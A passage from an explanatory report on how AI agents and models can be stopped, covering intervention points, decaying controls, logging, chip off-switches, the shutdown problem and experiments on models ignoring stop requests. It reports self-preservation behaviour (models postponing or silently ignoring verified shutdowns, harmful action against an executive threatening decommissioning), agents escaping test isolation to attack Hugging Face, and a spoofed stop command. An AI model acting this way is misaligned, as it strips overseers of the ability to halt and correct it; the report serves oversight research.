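| The program's server | Wholesaler or its cloud company | The program stops | The model still serves other customers, and someone can restart the program elsewhere |
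| The model's servers | Model provider | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running, with its last requests to the haulier and the bank already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | The chips no longer run the model | Equipment that does not depend on those chips; today's export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The machines in that building go off | Machines elsewhere; the cut may also damage the logs |

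The 39 earlier bookings stand in every row, and so do the noon emails unless someone cancels them at the mail service.

The rows are not in shutdown order. The wholesaler should probably start with the tools, because it controls them and the agent can do harm only through them. It should block the card and the haulier login together, since an agent that had lost only the card could keep reserving slots. It can then cancel the emails, copy the logs and stop the program, all without help from the model provider. But if an update had made the model misread dates for every customer, the provider would have to act too, because the program and the model usually run on different firms' servers and neither firm could complete the stop alone. Each customer would still have to correct its own bookings.

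Perez does not claim that the list is complete. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were meant to be isolated from one another during a test, but they exchanged messages through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Closing the store would have been a seventh way to intervene, by stopping the agents from communicating with one another.

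A stop command also has to come from someone entitled to give it. Perez describes a stranger who changed his display name to match the owner's and got an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand him its administrator rights. Perez concludes that something outside the agent should both check the command and carry it out. Blocking the payment card at the bank meets that condition, unlike typing "stop" into the agent's chat window.

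### Restrictions that lose their effect

A control can stop working without anyone switching it off. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined delivery company in which planner agents issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out the vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every trip needs a fresh route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Later the checkers start keeping verified routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore failed links. When the supervisor next closes a region, vehicles still go there. Every agent has acted within its role, and the usual performance figures look fine.

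The remedy Han and Boyle propose is a gate at the point where vehicles leave, which accepts a trip only with a current authorisation for its region. The company has to test the gate and give the supervisor the right to use it before the old control fails. They define the set of workable interventions as

F = {J : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u}

J is any intervention the supervisor is authorised to make. Risk is the worst-case chance that the forbidden result still happens, and Service is the useful work that continues. The limits ε and u are set in advance. A system stays reversible under this definition as long as F contains at least one intervention.

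In this invented example, the supervisor accepts at most a 1% risk of a trip into the closed region and wants at least 80% of other deliveries to continue. Withholding routes met both limits until the agents learned to reuse them, after which the risk rose to 30%. A total shutdown removes the risk but fails the second limit because it stops all deliveries. If the gate has a 0.5% risk and keeps 95% of other deliveries going, it meets both limits. Without the gate, F would be empty because no option would meet both.

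Han and Boyle are proposing research and have no data on how often controls decay in this way. They concede that a gate is easy to add once somebody knows about the bypass, and that the hard part is knowing about it beforehand. Their most practical suggestion is to write down what each restriction assumes and which changes should prompt a new test. The wholesaler's block on the haulier login, for instance, assumes that the agent can book only through that website. If staff later connect the agent to a telephone service, they should test the block again.

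### From a slower service to a full shutdown

Providers often need something milder than a shutdown. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options into five classes, drawing heavily on a 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues. (O'Brien here is Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, not the co-author of *Deep Ignorance*.) The scheme covers only models to which someone still controls access.

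In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined which of these controls Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented for their hosted models in May 2026. The table lists those findings alongside the five classes.

| Class | Examples from 2023 | Documented by the four providers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block particular accounts, or serve only an approved list | All four control access by account, project or role |
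| Frequency | Cap prompts, tool calls, users or applications | All four set limits; Anthropic's run from 50 requests a minute at Tier 1 to 4,000 at Tier 4 |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can take in, withdraw fine-tuning | All four filter outputs, each in a different way |
| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, cut off browsing or other tools | All four let customers define the tools an agent may call and the inputs it may give them |
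| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | All four document parts of a procedure |

The last row is the weakest. Ansari writes that all four providers have a partial off-switch, but the accompanying table lists one for only two of the three providers studied most closely. Anthropic's policy describes steps from throttling a customer to suspending and then terminating its access. On its page about retiring models, OpenAI promises advance notice and a transition period, which are sensible for a planned retirement but give little indication of what it would do in an emergency. Providers can evidently do more than they document, since OpenAI has restored an earlier GPT-4o and Anthropic has withdrawn two models at short notice.

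A provider can restrict a group of users only if it has already collected the information that identifies them. The US order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew access for everyone. It restored full access after training a filter to block the method shown to bypass its safeguards, replacing the shutdown with a restriction on capabilities.

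O'Brien and colleagues give two imagined cases to show how a provider might choose between restricting a model and withdrawing it. In the first, a company raises its limit on hourly prompts, and people use the model to run agents that spread propaganda against a small country's government. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it months later. In the second, attackers use a leaked model to find ways past a hosted model's filters. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but the attackers might break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

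Rollback can spare customers a complete loss of service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest moving them to an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators while the provider repairs the fault. The earlier model must still be available and must not have the same fault, so they also allow for withdrawing older versions. According to Perez, Microsoft asks its own developers, in a 2022 standard, to describe their rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint. Ansari thinks a provider could assemble a rollback procedure from existing software-release tools, but this doesn't establish that providers have one ready.

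Rolling back an agent's working environment is a separate task. OpenAI sells an agent sandbox that can save snapshots of its state. The other three providers mostly advise customers to build their own.

Some measures should take effect automatically. If a model starts to print instructions for making a pathogen, a person who reads them a minute later is too late to stop it. Simple counts can also trigger a restriction. Perez reports that a 2024 Chinese technical document tells providers to suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Other cases need judgement. Security staff may leave an intruder connected for a while to find out who it is, and they learn to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that the graded measures depend on thresholds set in advance and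 continuous monitoring.

Ansari found a working commercial basis for 15 of the 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms studied. This means that some version of each is in use, not that it would withstand an attack. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 adequate against users with few resources, three against the most capable users, and none against a state-level operator that runs the service itself. These are expert judgements, not test results, but the pattern is plausible because most of the controls depend on the operator's cooperation.

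### Taking over a task

A person who takes over from an agent has to understand the situation while there is still time to change it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which acts before or during operation, from oversight, which mostly reviews results afterwards. They warn that a person who merely approves predetermined decisions only appears to supervise an automated process. Some processes, such as fuel injection in an engine, are too fast for any person to supervise directly, so engineers set strict limits in advance. If the booking agent completes an order in ten seconds, a clerk watching the screen can't supervise it directly either, so the wholesaler would do better to make the agent wait for approval before each deposit.

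AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, gives similar advice in a non-binding guide to the EU's AI Act. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends that a person validate each action rather than review actions later and reverse the bad ones. In its example of a smart insulin pump, the system proposes a dose and shows the doctor the patient's blood values, and the doctor confirms or changes the dose before the patient takes it. AESIA also asks the provider to build an interface suited to different users, so the doctor sees medical information and technicians see software performance data. However autonomous the system is, people must be able to deactivate it immediately, and a continuity plan should keep the underlying work going.

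A useful screen for the clerk at the wholesaler would show the date each customer asked for, the date the agent booked, and the state of every step. Before the clerk can act, the program should suspend the agent's permission to act, or both might change the same booking. The clerk can leave any step that has not begun. If the program has sent a deposit but the haulier has not confirmed it, the clerk has to ask the haulier or the bank, because sending it again may mean paying twice, and assuming it arrived may lose the slot. Designers can reduce such cases by letting the agent finish any pair of steps that belong together, such as a reservation and its deposit, before the clerk takes control.

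When the agent regains control, it should not carry on from where it stopped, because its record of the bookings is now out of date. Han and Boyle suggest that a restarted system can reuse knowledge people still trust but should reject approvals issued before the restriction. The booking agent could keep its list of hauliers' prices, but it would have to read the corrected bookings and get new permission for any payment the clerk had approved that morning.

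Interrupting a chatbot may mean pausing a conversation so that a person can review it. California's PAUSE Act, a bill that did not become law, would have silenced a companion chatbot after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The delay could itself hurt someone in distress, so moderators would need to respond quickly.

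Chinese documents state the aim more generally. Perez quotes an official interpretation of guidelines from May 2026 that tells service providers to "establish emergency intervention mechanisms" and calls for people to keep control. Separate rules for human-like chat services, in force since July 2026, require providers that discover a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to store the records. These provisions let the provider decide most of how the interface works.

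The person nearest the danger may not have an account. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child who can't log in. A switch on the oven would help where an app would not, as long as the switch worked without the agent.

People who supervise a system that is usually right can trust it too much. AESIA suggests testing for this with deliberate errors, such as an unsuitable insulin dose that the doctor should catch. The wholesaler could include some weeks with deliberate errors in a rehearsal and count how many its clerks notice. AESIA would run such tests only in a separate environment, because an error planted in the live system could become a real one.

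### Logging

Staff need different records for deciding when to stop an agent and for repairing what it has done. A single wrong delivery date may look like a customer's unusual request, but forty orders in a row with dates outside the requested week point to a fault. The log therefore has to include both what the customer asked for and what the agent booked. Perez cites *SafetyDrift* (2026), in which Dhodapkar and Pishori tested a monitor that looks for agents moving step by step towards a violation. It detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. The warning helps only if the stop takes effect within those few steps.

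If the fault is in the model, the provider must find every affected account, so it needs a record of which version answered each request and for whom. That record identifies the wholesaler, but not necessarily the people who bought the furniture. O'Brien and colleagues note that the users of a customer's application are harder to identify than the customer. The wholesaler therefore has to record which request relates to which order.

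Reversing a booking takes still more detail, including the haulier's reference, the amount paid and the slot the agent gave up, if any. AESIA also wants systems to record the action they proposed or took and the one the responsible person finally chose. Without the second entry, staff reversing the agent's mistakes might also undo the clerk's corrections.

Providers may delete their logs before anyone discovers a mistake. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that some customers can arrange for no data to be kept. Google's standard retention tier is 90 days, with a 60-day tier for certain advanced models. If the wholesaler books deliveries eight weeks ahead, a customer might discover the mistake only on the delivery day, almost a month after OpenAI had deleted its logs. Shorter retention protects privacy, so the answer is probably for the wholesaler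 to keep its own record of bookings, but not every word that passed through the model.

Cutting the power can destroy the latest log entries or leave them half written, as Perez warns, because programs often hold them in memory before saving them. A safer program writes an entry to a separate machine before each action and another when the result arrives. If the power fails between the two, staff can see from the first entry that there is a deposit to check.

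The log should also be outside the agent's control. Han and Boyle would not rely on agents' reports about who holds authority, because the agents writing them are the ones being restricted. Anthropic and Google cryptographically sign some of their models' intermediate work, so their systems can detect changes when that work comes back in a later request. According to Ansari, outsiders cannot yet verify these records themselves.

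Even an intact log can leave doubt about whether a control works. Suppose someone let a second agent approve payments and the log did not record this. The block on the first agent might still work, but the supervisor could no longer show from the records that nothing had bypassed it. Manheim and Homewood add that auditing a log helps only if the audit can establish what happened.

### Off-switches built into chips

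All the controls described so far depend on the system's operator. A chip-level off-switch would work even if the operator refused to cooperate, because the processor would stop unless someone renewed its permission to run. Perez describes two proposals. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) suggested a security module that requires a regularly renewed licence key for the chip to operate. Petrie and Aarne (2025) described built-in software that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator.

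In a typical design, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing body, which signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. If the signature is valid, the chip runs for a further period, then stops unless it receives a new licence. Because each request contains a new number, nobody can reuse an old licence. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes repeating this check in thousands of separate blocks across each chip, so that disabling the check in a few blocks would not let the chip run without a licence.

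If chip licences last 30 days and expire at different times, a refusal to renew takes 15 days on average to stop a chip. One-day licences would cut the average to half a day, but a failure at the licensing body lasting more than a day would stop every chip that depended on it, including those running hospital systems.

The main advantage of a chip licence is that it could reach copies of published models that their developers cannot. Ansari regards hardware as the fallback when someone runs such a model on their own machine. But a switch that stops the whole processor stops every model on it. Licensing would also miss models small enough for home computers unless governments extended it to consumer chips, and it would not affect processors already sold without the feature.

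These designs are still proposals, and Perez found no law in force that covers the processors on which a model runs. Nvidia documents a related security feature, confidential computing, for its H100 and B200 processors. It can help prove which software ran in a protected part of a machine. None of the four providers offered such proof through its model service in May 2026, and Ansari expected that offering it would take roughly two to three years. Proving what ran is also easier than forcing a chip to stop when its owner can tamper with it at length in a laboratory.

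The switch would itself attract attackers. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. An attacker could keep forbidden chips running by stealing a licensing body's secret key, or stop chips that people needed by blocking its messages. Even a secure switch would only carry out the licensing body's decisions. Perez observes that the switch's value depends on who decides whether to renew a licence and what evidence they have.

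## Whether AI systems accept being stopped

An operator can often halt an agent without its cooperation, for example by revoking its login. But many stops begin with an instruction to the agent, and an agent with access to tools might ignore it or interfere with the controls. Theorists have asked when an agent would have reason to do so, and researchers have begun to measure how often current models keep working after being told to stop.

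### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

An agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even if it has no fear of death. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if ...". The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals would find some of the same intermediate steps useful.

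Thornley (2024) notes in *The shutdown problem* that words like "want" need only mean that an agent acts as if it wants something. To resist shutdown, the agent must also know that people could shut it down, and it must be able to interfere. MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system, apparently meets neither condition, so people can switch it off whatever its goal is.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument needs more assumptions than its supporters usually state. An agent may have several goals, and staying on may help with one but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. He especially doubts that an agent would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a global catastrophe, because the catastrophe would also frustrate many goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a mathematical version of the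 argument on similar grounds. It argues that a result that holds for most ways of rearranging an agent's values reveals little about how an agent with particular values will behave.

These are good objections to treating resistance as inevitable. But Thorstad is concerned with catastrophes that threaten humanity, and he accepts that some systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. Much smaller failures matter to the furniture wholesaler, such as an agent that finishes its batch of wrong bookings after being told to stop.

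### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what kind of agent would leave its off switch alone. In the game, an agent aims to benefit a person but is unsure whether its action will. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the agent off.

Suppose an AI agent is considering an action that it believes is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to a person. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is 0. If it switches itself off, the value is also 0. If it waits, a person who knows the true value will approve the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth half of 10 plus half of 0, or 5. The formula for option value makes the same comparison, and here the person's decision supplies the information.

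The gain shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the person makes mistakes. In the table, a person who errs 10% of the time stops a tenth of the good actions and approves a tenth of the bad ones.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 10% of the time | Wait, person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
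| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 7.9 |

If p is the agent's confidence that its action is right (at least 50%) and e is the person's error rate, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is better only when e is less than 1 − p, so the person must be wrong less often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a person who never errs, and loses by waiting for anyone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off between the agent's uncertainty and the person's mistakes in a more realistic model, where people err mostly when little is at stake.

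Sometimes an agent should not defer to a person who tries to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent that is confident and wrong is dangerous, because it would bypass people when they most need to stop it. Developers can't solve this by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

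The result also assumes that the agent is trying to benefit the person and treats a press of the switch as evidence about what the person wants. An agent that regarded the press as random would have no such reason to wait. If the agent could learn what people want in some other way, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

Even a perfectly rational person may not be enough to make an AI agent always defer if each knows something the other does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues give an example in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). An agent has code for deleting files and knows whether it suits an old or a new operating system, while only the person knows which system the computer runs. New code on the old system crashes the computer, a loss of 5. Suppose, with invented values for the other cases, that working code is worth 3 and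 old code on the new system does nothing. If the agent always asks, the person must decide without knowing which code it has, and can achieve at best 0.75 on average. If the agent runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.5, because the person can infer from being asked that the code is new. The agent serves the person better by sometimes not asking, but the person no longer decides whether old code runs.

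### Learning from interruptions

An agent might also learn to avoid being stopped without ever reasoning about shutdown. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to favour actions that have earned rewards. Suppose a robot can make ten deliveries an hour by a short route or seven by a long one, but staff on the short route stop it so often that it makes only five there. If the robot learns from its actual results, it will switch to the long route, where nobody stops it.

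In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to prevent this, a property they called safe interruptibility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that Orseau and Armstrong treated each interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour imposed from outside. Off-policy learning methods can estimate how well a course of action would work even while the agent is doing something else. If people limit how often they interrupt, such a method can learn the same behaviour as it would without interruptions. The robot would learn that the short route is worth ten deliveries and keep using it despite the interruptions.

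Perez adds that interruptions can also teach a system to seek them, and that only some learning algorithms can be made safe in this way. The result is useful for training because it ensures that interruptions don't distort what the agent learns, but the agent could still learn behaviour that interferes with the switch.

### What Thornley's theorems establish

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause that button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A developer could easily meet the first two requirements with an agent that does nothing. Thornley's three theorems show why all three requirements are hard to meet together.

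According to the first theorem, an agent that has a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will, under certain conditions, try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. According to the second, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. To avoid this, it would have to lack any preference between shutting down and carrying on in a great many situations, but a useful agent has to care about small differences between outcomes.

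The third theorem concerns patience, which makes an agent better at long projects but also willing to give up more to control its shutdown button. Suppose staying on is worth 100 to an agent ten steps from now. If the agent values each step at 90% of the one before, it would give up as much as about 35 today to secure that future, and if it values each step at 99%, about 90.

The theorems are conditional, and they don't show that any existing model resists shutdown. Developers can use them as a checklist, because an agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley briefly reviewed the conditions and found none where violating it would clearly help and developers could clearly train a useful agent to do so.

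Thorstad thinks it is easier than Thornley suggests to give up the condition that an agent cares about what happens but not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button along the way. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about the consequences should become less keen to continue. This reply works if the agent cares enough about people's wishes or welfare, but how far training can ensure that is part of the original problem.

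Another approach is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others in which agents in simple grid worlds learned to collect coins efficiently within any given running time, while choosing between shorter and longer runs at random. Thorstad objects that this can waste a lot of useful work. If a long run yields ten coins and a short one yields one, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 5.5. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown and how much damage their resistance would do.

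Perez describes an unusual proposal by Vincent Conitzer to make shutdown the agent's main goal. A system too weak to shut itself down would do useful work instead, while one strong enough to escape its controls would switch itself off. The scheme protects people only if developers then stop building stronger systems.

### When several agents share a switch

Agents that would each defer to a person may stop doing so when they work together. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give the example of two agents that each control an advertising campaign. A marketing manager can stop either one but sometimes makes mistakes. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, but is quite uncertain about both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%.

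If the other agent is off, each agent prefers waiting for the manager, valued at 0.49, to launching, valued at 0.48. The table shows what each agent expects when both are active, with the first agent's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Both agents would do fairly well by waiting, but the first can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. That cuts the second agent's expected result to 0.03, which it can raise to 0.10 by launching too. Neither can then do better by changing its choice alone, and both expect less than if both had waited. Each agent bypasses the manager because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

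With these settings, an agent working alone would stop deferring once it expected its campaign to earn more than 0.5. The example depends on agents being close to that limit, where a small change can push them over it. If running both campaigns brought a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected to earn 0.4 would wait when alone but not when the other agent was going ahead. Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference carries over to a group when the group's value is the sum of the values of each agent's actions, and report that it fails under many other ways of combining them. Their agents choose simultaneously and can't communicate. Communication could make a group easier or harder to stop, so developers would have to test agents together as well as one at a time.

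### What the experiments found

Perez and Thorstad both discuss a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which found that some leading models resisted shutdown to finish a task, sometimes even after being told to allow it. Critics of such experiments say that a model may simply be following its most prominent instruction, which is to complete the task. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared when researchers at DeepMind told three leading models more clearly how to shut down, or explained why they were being shut down. He also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one kind of task in which carrying on would do no serious harm.

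How often AI systems resist being stopped depends heavily on the test scenario. Perez reports that when Anthropic put leading models in a simulated company and threatened to decommission them, five of them took harmful action against the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. In a test with realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour linked to resisting shutdown was about 16%. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that scenarios built to provoke a conflict are a poor guide to everyday rates. Perez stresses that nobody has established how often models resist shutdown in real use.

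*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conditions closer to ordinary work. It inserted a request to stop into records of AI agents doing programming tasks and recorded how a model responded. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with AI. The study used 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each record, which made 63,000 tests across seven models. A model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature showing that the request came from its authorised operator.

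Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they hid fake stop requests in files and data that the model read. In that last set, the right response was to keep working.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check (Terminal-Bench) | Failed to stop, without it (Terminal-Bench) | Wrongly stopped on a fake request, out of 32 |
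|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Some of what looks like resistance in the middle column may be reasonable caution, because a message telling an agent to stop could come from an attacker. When Fable 5 couldn't check whether requests were genuine, it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones and all but one of the fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most requests of both kinds. With the check available, Fable 5 stopped every time on Terminal-Bench. However, the instructions in that version also identified the models' operator and listed the responses they could give, and this added clarity may account for part of the improvement.

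Authentication did not remove every failure. Qwen often called a request suspicious without using the check. In about 300 of the 63,000 tests, judging from the published percentages, a model confirmed that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. In one, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, explaining that it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. Such explanations resemble a conscientious worker's wish to finish a job more than a fear of death, though they don't prove what caused the behaviour.

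Compliance also depended on how the request was worded. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, while Kimi K3 failed most often, 7.4% of the time, when the request cited an emergency elsewhere in the company. Without the signature check, warnings that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget led to the highest failure rate, 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. In the main tests, Kimi K3 treated one budget warning as a reason to hurry. An operator who wants an agent to stop should probably say so without giving it a deadline.

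Operators also can't rely on monitoring for explicit refusals to catch an agent that fails to stop. In the tests without the signature check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the model neither stopped nor registered a refusal or delay.

Biyani and colleagues measured only how agents respond to a stop request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The tests covered programming tasks and assigned goals, so they provide little evidence about goals a model might have acquired in training. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models judged how likely the records were to come from tests. On average, they estimated a probability above 90% for the benchmark records. For the SWE-chat records, they estimated 79% once the stop request was included, about the same as for a separate set of real interactions. The SWE-chat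 results are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary programming work.

### Controls outside the model

Even a low failure rate matters when an operator has to stop many agents at once. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.3% chance of ignoring a request to stop, about three will carry on, and the chance that all of them stop is about 5%. If the agents are copies of one model, they may instead all misread the same message.

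Perez's case for stopping agents from outside applies whether or not models want to survive. Blocking an agent's payment card works equally well if the agent is hostile, confused or just eager to finish. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion with its own defences before it knew whose agents they were.

Groups of agents need a further safeguard, because an agent whose job is to fix faults may treat a deliberate stop as a fault. Han and Boyle suggest letting such agents propose repairs but not make them. A separate process, which the agents can't modify, would approve only repairs that keep existing restrictions in force.

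Cooperation is still useful because an agent that accepts the request can finish a half-made booking or record where it stopped, while a sudden cut may leave it unclear whether a payment went through. An operator can ask first and cut access if the agent has not stopped within a short time. The wholesaler might send the booking agent a signed request, then automatically block the agent's payment card and haulier login thirty seconds later. When agents are moving money quickly or damaging other systems, the operator should skip the request and cut access at once.

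For hosted systems, a model's reluctance to stop is a smaller obstacle than the theory alone might suggest, provided that the operator has controls that can stop the model even when its training fails, and that the model can't reach them. A law that required only that a model be trained to obey a stop command would leave out these controls.

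## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and whether people use the controls

Somebody still has to use the controls outside the model. The most detailed evidence on how often that happens comes from Perez, who studied the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of harms and near misses. The May 2026 copy held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop coding rules, then applied the rules to the other 1,400.

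Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read the reports on every incident and recorded what had stopped the system and what could have stopped it. Perez then resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance. The study excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

### What stopped the systems

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Apologies, later patches and lawsuits did not count as stops. The table lists what stopped the system in the other 241.

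| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Technical cut-offs, which are closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, were the rarest kind of stop. Most stops came from institutions. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist and antisemitic messages. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022.

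Some cases are hard to classify as a stop or no stop. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and Perez counts this as a stop. When the evidence was too close to call, Perez classified the case as a stop. Classifying those cases as no stop would raise the share with no stop to about 86%.

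### What was missing

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had one available that nobody used. In another 506, a stop was technically possible, but the legal authority to carry it out or compel it was missing. In the remaining 126, somebody would have had to build the technology needed for a stop.

American courts used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, for years while researchers documented its errors and racial skew. The case illustrates a legal gap, since no institution had been set up to suspend or withdraw the program. The pattern is the opposite for AI systems that cause physical harm and for AI agents.

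| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Tools that are not agents | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row is less informative about software agents than it looks, because only six of the 30 agents that lacked a technical stop were software agents, while 15 were vehicles and eight were robots. The missing technology was also often a way to detect danger. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky, killing its driver. Perez classes this as missing technology, but the car had a brake pedal, so another coder might have classed it as an available stop that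 nobody used.

AI agents were stopped in 32% of the incidents involving them, compared with 18% for tools that are not agents. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

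### How reliable the figures are

The database contains only reported incidents. If a bank's staff notice a faulty model and switch it off before anyone loses money, the public will probably never hear of it. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of how often attempts to stop AI systems succeed, and it can't be used as the share of harm averted in the earlier hosting example.

The two models' classifications of what had stopped a system matched in 80% of the retained incidents, but their classifications of what could have stopped it matched in only 60%. They often differed when a company could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to do so. If no other rule settled such a case, Perez classed the stop as available but unused. The 340 unused stops therefore probably include some cases where a company saw no reason to stop its system, as well as cases where people failed to act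 in time.

The models' coding could also be wrong when they agreed. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious cases, and changed the coding of five.

The finding that the usual gap was a lack of authority also depends heavily on how deepfakes were coded. One coding rule treats harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because what is mainly missing is a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Both models cited this rule for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Perez's own check recounts as technical only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement, which lowers the legal share from 80% to 68%. Counting all 249 as technical would lower it to 41%. There is some support for doing so, since Perez also recorded that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance.

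### Trusting the machine

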